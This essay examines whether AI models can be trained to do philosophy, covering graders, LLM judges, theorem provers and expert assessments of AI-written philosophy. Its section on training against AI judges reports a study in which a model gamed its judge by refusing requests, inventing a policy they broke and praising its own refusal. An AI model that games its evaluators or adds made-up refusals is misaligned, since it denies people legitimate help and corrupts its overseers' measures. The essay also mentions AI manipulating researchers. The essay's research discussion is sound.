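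In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues that thought experiments use the same ability as everyday reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Someone who judges that Smith wouldn't know who will get the job is doing much the same thing as someone who judges that a vase would have broken if it had fallen. If he is right, philosophy needs no special faculty of intuition, and a model that reasons well about hypothetical situations in engineering or law already has much of what a philosopher uses. The experiments on order and wording are a problem for this view, because they show that this ordinary ability can go wrong in the unusual cases that philosophers like to discuss.

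Even if Williamson is right to call philosophy a science, the same training may not work for it, because training depends on whether mistakes have detectable consequences. An AI that came to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at its tasks, but one with a mistaken view about moral responsibility could build bridges and cure diseases without ever encountering a sign that it was wrong.

Dai's view can seem true by definition. Physics and logic were once parts of philosophy, and both became separate subjects as people found dependable methods for them. If "philosophy" means whatever questions are left, it naturally lacks an understood method. But an AI that found a good method for questions about free will would still have succeeded, even if people then stopped calling those questions philosophy.

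Philosophical arguments are also harder to check than mathematical proofs. A computer may need only a few minutes to check a proof that took years to find. A philosophical argument succeeds only if it has an answer to every objection, each answer survives every further objection, and so on. Checking this is more like checking whether a chess move is the best one, which is in general no easier than finding the best move. A list of objections philosophers have already answered doesn't help much, because a new objection might refute the argument.

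But this comparison with chess is less discouraging than it looks. Nobody could prove that AlphaGo's 37th move was the best one, and AlphaGo Zero learned to play superbly from the final result of each game, without anyone marking its individual moves. The debate over Frankfurt's example has gone on since 1969 without producing a final result. Unless someone finds another way to score philosophy, the lack of a final result is a more serious obstacle than the difficulty of checking each step.

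Byrnes has remarked that humans did mathematics without proof checkers. They had no answer keys for new problems either, only their own judgement and one another's, and mathematics still advanced for over two thousand years after Euclid. So some kinds of learner can make progress without an external program that marks their answers. But Byrnes thinks that people learn in a way current language models don't, so he doesn't see this as a reason to expect those models to make progress in philosophy without such a program.

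Long before computers, mathematicians were also better than philosophers at agreeing on errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake, and Kempe and other mathematicians accepted that the proof had failed. Philosophers kept arguing about the scientist in the black-and-white room even after Jackson changed his mind. If AI needs a community that can agree on its errors, philosophy is worse off than mathematics was in 1879.

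### A contradiction in Gödel's argument for God

In some parts of philosophy, a program can find such errors, and at least once it has found an important one that people had overlooked. The logician Kurt Gödel left notes containing a formal argument that God exists. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated the argument into a language that automated theorem provers could use, and one of these, LEO-II, found that the assumptions in Gödel's version contradict one another. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) explains how.

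The argument uses the idea of a "positive" property, roughly one that is good without qualification. The contradiction needs only four of its elements:

1. For any positive property, it is possible that something has it.
2. A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily brings with it every property that the thing has.
3. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.
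4. Necessary existence is a positive property.

Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself. So it is true, in an empty way, that anything with this property would have every other property too, just as it is true that all the unicorns in this room can sing. By the second element, this impossible property is then an essence of everything. If a thing had necessary existence, there would have to be something that isn't identical to itself, which is absurd. Therefore nothing could have necessary existence. But the first and fourth elements together imply that something could have it.

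The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument avoids the flaw with a simple condition that a thing must have its own essences. This excludes the impossible property, and automated tools confirmed that Scott's version is consistent. Gödel may just have left the condition out. Even so, the flaw was discovered only when a program searched for it, after philosophers and logicians had discussed the argument for decades.

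LEO-II applies explicit rules of logic and did not learn from philosophers' writing. It is therefore a small example of what Dai calls a white box, limited to the one part of philosophical reasoning that people have managed to write down as an algorithm. It also can't have inherited philosophers' habit of overlooking the gap. A language model might have, since Gödel's and Scott's versions are so similar that it is easy to mistake the first for the second. But a language model can now translate an argument into formal logic, run a prover on it and explain the result, which took Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo a lot of manual work.

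Humans still have to judge whether the translation into formal language is faithful, in mathematics as well as in philosophy. Lean, the program that checked Claude's work on invariant subspaces, accepts a theorem only if each step follows from the ones before, but Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine confirms that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself traced every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the original problem. That was possible because mathematicians agree on what a Hilbert space is, whereas philosophers don't agree on what makes a property positive or what "could have done otherwise" means.

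Provers have also shown that Scott's repaired version implies that everything true is necessarily true, a consequence the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed out in 1987. If that were so, Jones could never have decided differently, whether or not Black was waiting to intervene. Most philosophers would take this as a reason to reject one of the axioms, but someone sufficiently convinced of the axioms could accept the conclusion instead. A prover can show that we have to choose between the two, and a model trained on checkable proofs should become very good at finding such choices. But making the choice requires judging whether the axioms are more plausible than the claim that Jones could have decided differently, and a proof checker can't score that judgment.

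## Proposals for training philosophical judgement without checkable answers

A proof checker can't score judgements like the one about Jones, so teaching a model to make them through reinforcement learning requires another source of scores. People have proposed getting the scores from human philosophers, from other AI models, or from a model's record on questions with checkable answers.

### A ladder of graders

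In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog proposed that human philosophers write tests of philosophical skill and grade AIs on them, and that developers train the AIs to get higher grades. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, this should produce AIs that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. Bulldog estimates that current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, so philosophers can still easily judge the first generation.

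Graders score essays on skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. A grader who rejects compatibilism should still give top marks to a compatibilist essay that draws a useful distinction and answers the best objections. A conclusion lowers the grade only if it is so wrong that the reasoning must have failed somewhere, such as the conclusion that the Earth is flat. Bulldog also suggests using several different models and trusting the conclusions they agree on, although different models already give similar answers for reasons that may be unrelated to truth.

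The plan works only as long as recognising good philosophy stays easier than producing it. Bulldog's example is Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the late twentieth century. Many readers can tell that Parfit's work is very good, but hardly any of them could have written it. However, Hume's first readers failed to recognise the quality of the *Treatise*, so recognising good philosophy isn't always easier when the plan needs it to be.

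Bulldog admits that the gap might close as AIs improve, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if it closed abruptly. A gradual loss could do as much damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of graders keeps 95% of what was good about the previous generation's standards and replaces the rest with something that merely resembles it. About 60% of the original standards would survive after 10 generations and about 36% after 20, even though each generation looked fine to the one that graded it. Philosophers could grade every generation themselves, but then the AIs couldn't improve beyond what philosophers can recognise. On Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires.

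Greater skill also might not lead to the truth. Bulldog considers the possibility that the ideal Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total wellbeing. In that case the ladder would produce brilliant defenders of both views. Bulldog replies that anyone competent enough at biology can see that evolution happened, and that something similar is presumably true of ethics. But the analogy gives only modest support, because Kantians and utilitarians have no evidence comparable to the fossils and breeding experiments that would look very different if evolution were false.

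### Judging an argument as a search through objections

Bulldog's premise seems right for many kinds of work, but it may fail for philosophical arguments if they, like chess moves, are as hard to judge as to find.

In the debate over Frankfurt's example, Kane and Widerker objected that Black must rely on some sign of what Jones is about to decide. In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb replied with a case that needs no sign, in which a process in the agent's brain will produce the decision at a set moment unless the agent makes it independently at that same moment. Critics have objected to this case too. An argument stands if every objection to it fails, and an objection fails if at least one reply to it stands. Each new objection or reply can therefore reverse the verdict on the original argument, so a reader's conclusion may depend on where they stop reading.

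The number of branches grows quickly. If every claim drew three replies, the tenth layer alone would contain 3¹⁰, or 59,049, replies. Dai points out that nobody knows how deep or wide the tree has to be before a question is settled. Philosophers who have read the same literature, and so know the same part of the tree, can still disagree about the conclusion. They also rely heavily on intuition when they choose which branches to explore.

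AIs could extend the tree far faster than people can, but Dai worries that they may have poor judgement about which lines of argument to pursue. The tree may also grow too large for anyone to read in the time available, and people will then be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions. Dai considers it enormously risky to transition to advanced AI before people understand how philosophy works or AIs can reach correct philosophical conclusions on their own.

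Bulldog's graders have an easier task than Dai's searchers because they assess skill rather than truth. A weak chess player can identify a strong one by counting wins, without searching the game tree. Philosophers don't win or lose, so graders have to judge the arguments themselves, and good judges can be wrong about surprising ones. If the commentators who thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake had been grading it during training, they would have taught it not to play that move.

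People may still be able to recognise some good philosophy without a complete search. A reader can often tell that an objection is new and relevant by looking at only a layer or two of the tree, though deciding whether it succeeds may require looking at many more. A ladder of graders could therefore make models much better at finding objections and drawing distinctions without improving their final verdicts much.

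### Training against an AI judge

Developers could also have one AI model score another throughout training, with no philosophers involved. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tried this on mathematics, where they could check afterwards whether it worked.

Their student was a small model with 1.7 billion weights, and the main judge had 32 billion. To train the judge, they collected the student's attempts at mathematics problems and had an even larger model label each attempt right or wrong. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and training rewarded it whenever the verdict matched the label. The student then attempted each of 3,000 problems eight times. The judge scored these attempts without access to the correct answers, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

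The researchers compared several judges by testing the students on five mathematics competitions:

| Source of the scores in training | Student's average result |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| A conventional scoring model that doesn't write out reasoning (best of three) | 36.1% |
| The student itself | 38.8% |
| The student itself, after training as a judge | 37.8% |
| The larger model | 41.9% |
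| The larger model, after training as a judge | 43.4% |

So a judge with no more knowledge than the student improved the student without an answer key. The student's 43.4% was also higher than the 39.6% it reached when trained with an ordinary answer key, on problems whose answers a simple program could check. This is encouraging for the use of reinforcement learning outside mathematics.

But the experiment is weaker support for the ladder than it seems. The biggest gains came from a judge much more capable than the student, and Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that this difference in ability is essential. On the ladder, graders have to improve models that are at least as good as they are. The closest match in the experiment, the student that judged itself, gained 3.6 points, and training it as a judge did not increase that gain.

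The judge also had to train on the right kind of answers. When the researchers trained the larger model to judge attempts by other models, it became more accurate on those attempts, but the student did slightly worse than with the untrained judge. A judge trained to grade human philosophers' papers might likewise grade a model's essays badly, since they are likely to contain different mistakes.

In mathematics, the judge had an advantage it would not have in philosophy, because each problem had a right answer and a stronger model could therefore label the practice attempts fairly reliably. The researchers also tried open-ended requests, where the student compared pairs of its own responses. In creative writing, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. But another AI model picked the winners, so the increase shows only that the student learned to write responses that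 this model would choose more often.

Training with a judge that is usually right can still make a model worse. In a separate experiment, the judges had the correct answers and only had to decide whether a student's formula meant the same thing. One judge agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases, and training with it lowered a model's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%. Training with a judge that agreed on 95% of them raised the score to 31.8%. Two other checkers had disagreed on these cases, so both judges were probably more accurate on ordinary answers. It is hard to say what 95% accuracy would mean in philosophy, because the people whose verdicts would set the standard often disagree.

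Models can also learn to exploit a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against LLM judges that wrote out their reasoning. One model learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that the requests broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. It scored very well with the judge it was trained against and with stronger judges not used in its training. A model trained to write philosophy might similarly learn to raise its score by claiming to have considered every objection.

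Even a judge that nobody can trick has opinions. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay from August 2026, argues that training against an AI judge of philosophical quality would pull a model towards whatever the judge already believes. The pull can be strong even if the bias is slight. Suppose a model writes eight equally good essays on free will, five of them compatibilist, and the judge gives the compatibilist ones 7 out of 10 and the others 6. The average is

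(5 × 7 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 6.625

The compatibilist essays score 0.375 above the average and the others 0.625 below it, so training makes the model more likely to defend compatibilism. If nothing counteracts this, repeated rounds can push the model towards writing only compatibilist essays, although the judge never rated them more than one mark higher. The judge's beliefs then become a new limit on how good the model can get at philosophy.

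Developers could reduce this bias by comparing compatibilist essays only with one another. That wouldn't help if the judge overrates a certain style of argument, or if it misses an ambiguity in "could have done otherwise" that many philosophers also miss.

Another option is to give the judge a good answer to compare against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes AI judges more accurate, and that answers written by people help even strong judges. In philosophy, however, this would again limit the AI to the level of the best writer. A judge given Frankfurt's paper could probably recognise an essay that falls short of it, but might also mark down an essay that goes beyond it.

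### Choosing rules of reasoning by their record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan comes from Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of advanced AI. As Bulldog describes it, developers would first train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they prefer simple theories or insist on fitting every observation, and whether they trust intuitions about general principles more than intuitions about particular cases.

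The developers would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would ask the AIs that did best philosophical questions and trust the answers. They could also combine the views of several successful AIs to guard against the peculiarities of any one constitution.

This plan works only if premise 4 of the imitation argument is false, at least for methods of reasoning. If Williamson is right that philosophers reason much as other people do, rules that work elsewhere should work in philosophy too. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that much of philosophy extends ordinary clear thinking and uses habits, such as preferring simpler theories, that have worked in subjects with more objective answers.

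However, two constitutions could do equally well on every test and still lead AIs to different philosophical conclusions. Suppose one AI gives up a general principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, and another gives up the intuition. In physics an experiment can often settle such a conflict, so both might make the same predictions, and their records would give no reason to prefer either. But in Frankfurt's example, the first AI would conclude that Jones is responsible, while the second would keep the principle that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise.

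An AI might also have methods that work well in other fields but fail to apply them to philosophy. Isaac Newton was better at physics than anyone else of his time, but he also calculated from biblical prophecies that the world would not end before 2060.

Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail because some answers depend on having the right intuitions to start with. He hopes superintelligent AIs will have better intuitions than people because they won't share biases such as our difficulty imagining very large numbers. But they might have other biases, like the one towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in most chatbots.

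In the comments on the plan on Forethought's website, Bulldog accepted that developers should also test the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers people feel sure of. This would help to separate constitutions that perform equally well in physics. But in ancient Greece, such a test might have included the claim that slavery is acceptable, and it would have eliminated the AIs that concluded otherwise. Another commenter argued that a good way of reasoning must do more than extrapolate from examples with known answers. One should also ask whether the AIs' basic rules seem plausible in themselves. This is sensible, but it makes human judgement about philosophical method part of the test again.

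Bulldog would use several of these methods together and put the most trust in the conclusions they agree on. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs fall short of that, he thinks they are likely to get closer than people do.

### Getting AIs to reason in ways people would endorse

Carlsmith worries more about whether AIs will do philosophy in the way people want than about whether they will be able to do it well. Bulldog supports Carlsmith's optimism about ability with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected for reproduction, which favoured general intelligence, and people then used that intelligence for philosophy, including problems like Newcomb's that they were never selected to solve. Training AIs to be generally intelligent might likewise make them better at philosophy.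 Bulldog concedes, though, that better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent with one another, which doesn't help if its starting beliefs were wrong.

Carlsmith notes that people may want philosophical help from AIs well before AIs surpass them at everything, and getting that help early might take special training.

Carlsmith sees extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases as one important task of philosophy. For example, the everyday idea of cruelty doesn't settle whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend that idea, though people still care which way an AI chooses. If so, teaching ethics to an AI would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics, where any intelligent being might arrive at the same methods.

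His main example of the danger is manipulation. A superintelligent AI would have many ways to influence people, some of them too subtle for people to understand. To avoid manipulating anyone, it would have to extend the human concept of manipulation to those cases as people would if they could think them through. An AI might know exactly how people would classify those cases and still classify them differently.

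Carlsmith doesn't think people need to solve all of philosophy before they build advanced AI. People already get many philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to everyday ethical choices, usually without serious consequences. It also takes little philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He suggests first building AIs that follow instructions and avoid such obviously dangerous behaviour, then using them to work on the subtler problem. Manipulation is an exception, because the AIs that help with this research could already be able to manipulate the researchers.

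Carlsmith also explains why philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick tests. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast today, but people can grade the same forecaster's predictions about next month, or predictions made ten years ago. Engineers who can't safely test an argument that a powerful new AI is harmless can test similar arguments on less dangerous systems. Philosophy, especially ethics, has no such easier test. People can observe philosophers coming to agree, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

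This problem might be partly avoidable if Carlsmith is right that some philosophical questions have no answer independent of human reflection. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such questions should be easier for an AI, since what people would value under given conditions can be verified. For example, researchers could have an AI predict what a group of people will think about animal experiments after a month of discussion, then hold the discussion and compare. But if the group's conclusions are as sensitive to what comes up first as philosophers' verdicts on trolley problems are, there may be no single answer to what people would conclude on reflection. Carlsmith accepts that different people might end up with different philosophies however long they reflect.

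### Whether training on checkable problems does harm

The plans so far add something to current training, but *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* raises the possibility that developers should remove some of it. It suggests that heavy reinforcement learning on checkable problems damages a model's ability to do philosophy. If so, an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before most of that training) might be better at philosophy than the finished model.

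The essay suggests three possible kinds of damage: models may produce a narrower range of ideas, stop admitting uncertainty, and write worse. The second follows from how developers usually score answers. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer scored -1, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right. A model that has learned to always guess might give a confident answer to "Which moral theory is correct?", when a good philosopher would first explain why the question is still open.

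The evidence for this hypothesis is suggestive at best. Yue and colleagues' results fit narrowing, but those of Liu and colleagues at Nvidia count against it. The essay also cites OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. But o3 and o1 are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a single kind of training.

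Models' answers also begin to narrow before reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Studies have found that answers become less varied at every stage of post-training, although they mostly measured variety in wording rather than ideas. Some of the lost answers were bad, so part of the loss is welcome. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature, or asking for several different ones at once, may recover the rest. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may reduce variety, but it also teaches models to check their steps and keep a long argument coherent, which philosophers need to do as well.

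Even finding a suitable checkpoint could be difficult. Developers often mix different kinds of training, and a model that has had no reinforcement learning may still have learned to imitate the written reasoning of an older model that had.

According to the essay, no known test compares checkpoints on philosophy, so the hypothesis remains untested. The essay suggests starting with downloadable models that come in base, chatbot and reasoning versions. Philosophers could ask each version questions with a false premise, such as "Why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?", and record which versions reject the premise. They could also select the best of many essays from each version and grade how well it weighs alternatives and keeps track of its own uncertainty.

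The essay suggests that one version of a model could generate ideas while a more rigorous version attacks them. AlphaGo similarly used a network trained only on human games to suggest moves, but its search also relied on a second network, trained on the results of finished games, to evaluate positions.

### Philosophy as a matter of scale

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that AI systems will come to drive a large part of philosophical research. He thinks the kind of technology that leading AI companies already have is enough for this, without better training. Philosophy would then become capital-intensive, and those who could afford more computing would get better results.

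Strohmaier agrees with sceptics that the prose of AI-written papers is often dreadful, that models tend to dwell on minor technicalities, and that there is no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem. But questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in another, and he thinks this suits AI very well. A question about what exists may depend on how language refers to things, how people could know the answer, and what physics says. A person can master only a few of these subjects. AI agents could search all of them for relevant claims, translate published theories into formal language and use software to look for counterexamples. This takes some originality, but Strohmaier thinks models have already shown enough of it in mathematics.

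One reply is that counterexamples help most where a program can check them. Strohmaier accepts that formal areas, such as decision theory and parts of metaphysics, are among the most promising. In other areas, he expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium" by considering thousands of options and trying different ways of combining the judgements recorded in the literature.

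The choice between those ways of combining judgements can decide the result, however. Imagine three philosophers who accept that Frankfurt's example refutes the link between responsibility and alternatives only if Jones couldn't have done otherwise and is nevertheless responsible:

| | Jones couldn't have done otherwise | Jones is responsible | The example succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First philosopher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
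| Second philosopher | Yes | No | No |
| Third philosopher | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each philosopher's views are consistent. A system will find that the example succeeds if it combines their views on the premises, but that it fails if it combines their conclusions. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements on connected questions can satisfy a few reasonable conditions and always avoid such conflicts. Running more methods on more computers would usefully show which conclusions hold under most of them, but someone would still have to decide what to believe when the methods give different results.

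Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, who moved from philosophy into the AI and software industry, are building a system of this kind. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes their working prototype, Pensatura. It coordinates many AI tasks to look up sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them.

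Pensatura's records list each argument's premises and give an account of how they are supposed to support the conclusion. The records can also include reasons for and objections to that claim of support. The system keeps rival interpretations of an author side by side and separates what the author argued from later improvements. This amounts to a written version of Dai's tree, in which a critic can attack one branch without reconstructing the rest.

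Pensatura uses Lean to check arguments that it has translated into formal logic, and it has some machinery for estimating probabilities. Together these can show how fragile a valid argument is. If an argument has six independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each is 80% likely, the chance is about 26%. Lean can't determine whether 90% or 80% is the better estimate for a premise such as "Jones is responsible". That requires the kind of judgement that the other proposals are meant to train.

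Clay reports that Pensatura already uses around 2 billion tokens a day, and expects it to use hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027. At about 13,000 tokens per journal article, 2 billion tokens is the length of about 150,000 articles, although much of this is presumably text that the system reads or intermediate work. Nobody could check more than a tiny sample of it, which is the situation Dai fears.

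For now the system deals only with philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give to an AI that helped design the tests used to evaluate it. In the long term, Clay wants its philosophical judgement to be good enough to challenge the best specialists and fast enough to inform decisions in government and medicine. Justin Weinberg, the philosopher who edits Daily Nous, introduced Clay's article with mixed feelings. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers. Clay is asking other philosophers to help work out what would make the system's philosophy good.

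## Expert assessments of philosophy written by AI

Every plan for teaching a model philosophical judgement depends on someone telling good AI philosophy from bad. Philosophers have tried this in experiments, at a leading journal and, recently, in a competition. Most of these attempts could show that a model writes philosophy about as well as people do. Whether an attempt could also show that the model writes better philosophy than people do depends on what the judges had to decide and what they compared the model's work with.

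### Mistaking a model for Daniel Dennett

The best-known experiment tested whether a model could pass for a particular philosopher. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants read the five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

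| Judges | Number | How often they picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | About as often as the experts |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | Close to 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to score 80%, but the experts scored 51%. They would get that score by recognising Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessing the rest of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 is about 0.51. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

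*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, takes such results to mean that GPT-3 can write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers, and that it convincingly replicates philosophical reasoning, at least for non-specialists. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the judges had to decide who wrote an answer, not how good it was. If the model had produced an objection to compatibilism that Dennett couldn't meet, the experts would have had an excellent reason to think that Dennett didn't write it. At best, the model could reduce the experts to guessing, so the experiment couldn't detect philosophy better than Dennett's.

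The model's answers to two questions may have been more popular than Dennett's only because they were more typical of him, not because they were better. A model trained on everything Dennett wrote will lean towards the points he made most often, in the words he used most often, whereas Dennett himself could say something new.

The result is still impressive as a test of imitation. GPT-3 fooled specialists about half the time by copying alone, even though it was far weaker than current models and had no reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

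### How knowing the author affects a judge

One way to improve expert assessments is to have philosophers rate the quality of anonymous answers. Yibo Meng and colleagues did this with 16 philosophy scholars, whom they also interviewed over three years about AI in philosophical discussion. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that the participants increasingly recognised AI's formal competence but also "sharpened the boundaries" of what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking.

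The scholars may have learned from experience what models lack, or they may have raised their standard each time a model met it, as some people did with intelligence when computers began to beat chess champions. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking philosophers to write down in advance what would convince them, then holding them to it three years later. The group was also small. If 8 of 16 scholars preferred a model's answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way.

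In principle, blind ratings can identify work that is better than the judge's own, since a judge can give an anonymous answer a higher mark than they would give their own. This assumes that judges can recognise better work, which Bentham's Bulldog also has to assume for the ladder of graders.

Judges who know that a model wrote a text have a reason to read it less generously. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, in a piece that Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and often know too little to check the details, so they need evidence about how good the evidence is. Expert authorship is a sign that a text deserves attention because, in Schwitzgebel's view, human experts think better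 than language models, and even their choice of words reflects things they are sensitive to without realising it. An expert who only approves a model's draft doesn't provide the same sign, because it is easy to accept a word that is roughly right.

Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter disagreed, because published papers vary a great deal and the author has usually thought about the subject much harder than the referees have. Miller granted this for authors the reader already respects, but wasn't sure how much more inclined a philosopher should be to read a random paper by an unknown human than a random paper by an AI.

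Schwitzgebel's rule is a sensible way to ration reading time as long as human experts think better than AI. But it can't help anyone find out whether they still do, because it assumes that they do.

A commenter who had given Claude some half-written papers to finish described a related problem. Claude's reasoning was occasionally hard to follow, and the commenter wasn't confident that it made sense or was worth the effort of understanding. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage would turn out to be coherent. Suppose that nine in ten difficult passages by published philosophers make sense on a careful reading, and one in three by a model (invented figures). A busy reader would be right to work through the philosophers' passages and skip the model's. But if a model ever did reason better than its readers, its best arguments would probably be among the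 passages they found hard, so this reader would miss them.

Removing the author's name is the standard way to keep assessors from knowing whether an AI wrote a text, and it mostly works for short texts. The philosopher Matthew Braham shared a test in which people try to tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones. He reported that his colleagues got between 53% and 66% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. But Braham says longer and more complex texts are easier to identify, so assessors may recognize an AI-written philosophical essay by its style even without a name on it.

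### Ranking ideas beside famous ones

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau devised a test that partly avoids the problem of style by having judges read short summaries of ideas instead of whole essays. *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, sets out the rules. Three judges, who each have a philosophy degree or are studying for one, each read four summaries of less than a page. Three of the summaries describe ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work, that are new to the judge, and one describes an idea generated by an AI. Each judge ranks the four ideas by how impressive it would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI passes the test if at least two judges rank its idea third or better.

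The encyclopedia's ideas set a high standard, since Pfau's examples of suitable ones include Kripke's argument about Hesperus. This makes Pfau's test better than most at detecting work beyond the judges' own ability. Few philosophy graduates have had an idea that belongs in an encyclopedia, so an AI idea that compared well with three from the encyclopedia would very likely be better than anything the judge had thought of.

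The pass mark, on the other hand, is low. An AI idea exactly as impressive as the other three would avoid last place 75% of the time, and would pass with at least two of three judges

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 0.84

or 84% of the time. Even an idea with only an even chance of avoiding last place would pass the whole test half the time. Evidence that AI had surpassed the philosophers in the encyclopedia would need a stricter rule, such as requiring all three judges to rank the AI idea first. An equally good idea would manage that by luck only once in 64 tests.

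Pfau also planned to choose the AI's ideas to maximise the chance of success, and allowed any amount of prompting or further training as long as the prompt contained no ideas from the same subfield. That is reasonable for testing a model at its best, but it means that a person does much of the judging. In the comments on *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, one reader worried that Pfau's selection of the human ideas would be biased, and Pfau agreed to have each judge choose and summarise them for the next judge. Another reader pointed out that an AI might offer an idea that someone had already published. Judges who don't know the literature well enough to recognise the encyclopedia's ideas might not recognise a published one either.

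Pfau intended to recruit the judges in late 2025. While the question was still open, traders on Manifold put the AI's chance of passing at 15%, but they were guessing what three judges would decide, not assessing any philosophy.

A summary also leaves out most of what makes philosophy difficult. Frankfurt's idea that someone could be responsible for an act they couldn't have avoided, if what made it unavoidable played no part in what they did, is good even in one sentence, but his paper is famous because the case of Jones and Black makes the idea convincing. To find out whether AI can make an idea convincing, philosophers have to read more than a summary.

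### An article in a leading journal

In July 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, one of the most respected journals in moral and political philosophy, published an article that its editors knew Claude had mostly written. The listed author, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares working with Claude to how a heavy-handed supervisor in some fields writes with a doctoral student. Goldstein focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

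So the article is a joint work, and Goldstein kept much of the work that people most doubt AI can do, which is making judgements such as choosing a thesis worth defending, noticing that an argument has gone wrong and deciding when a draft is good enough. Still, the case shows that a model can develop a thesis into an article that a leading journal will accept, with an expert guiding it and catching its mistakes. That was well beyond GPT-3, whose answers to Dennett's questions were only a few sentences or paragraphs long.

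Philosophers reacted strongly to the article but said less about its merits than one might hope. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), counted more than 340 comments under Goldstein's account of the work, from people who were either furious or thrilled. The discussion soon turned to the purpose of philosophy. Goldstein's stated aim is to discover new and important truths, and some commenters agreed that philosophers should use AI if it helps with this. Others wanted to quit their jobs and write slowly in the woods with pen and paper.

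The main complaint about the text itself was that it is wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, remarks that this is hardly a new problem in the subject. She replies similarly to the common criticism that AI only repeats old ideas in new words, asking which philosophers can honestly claim an entirely new idea. Much of their work is interpreting, analysing and surveying what others have said. This is a fair defence of AI-written articles as ordinary philosophy, but it doesn't suggest that they are better than that. It would also fit the tendency to reuse ideas that Epoch AI found when it tested models on research.

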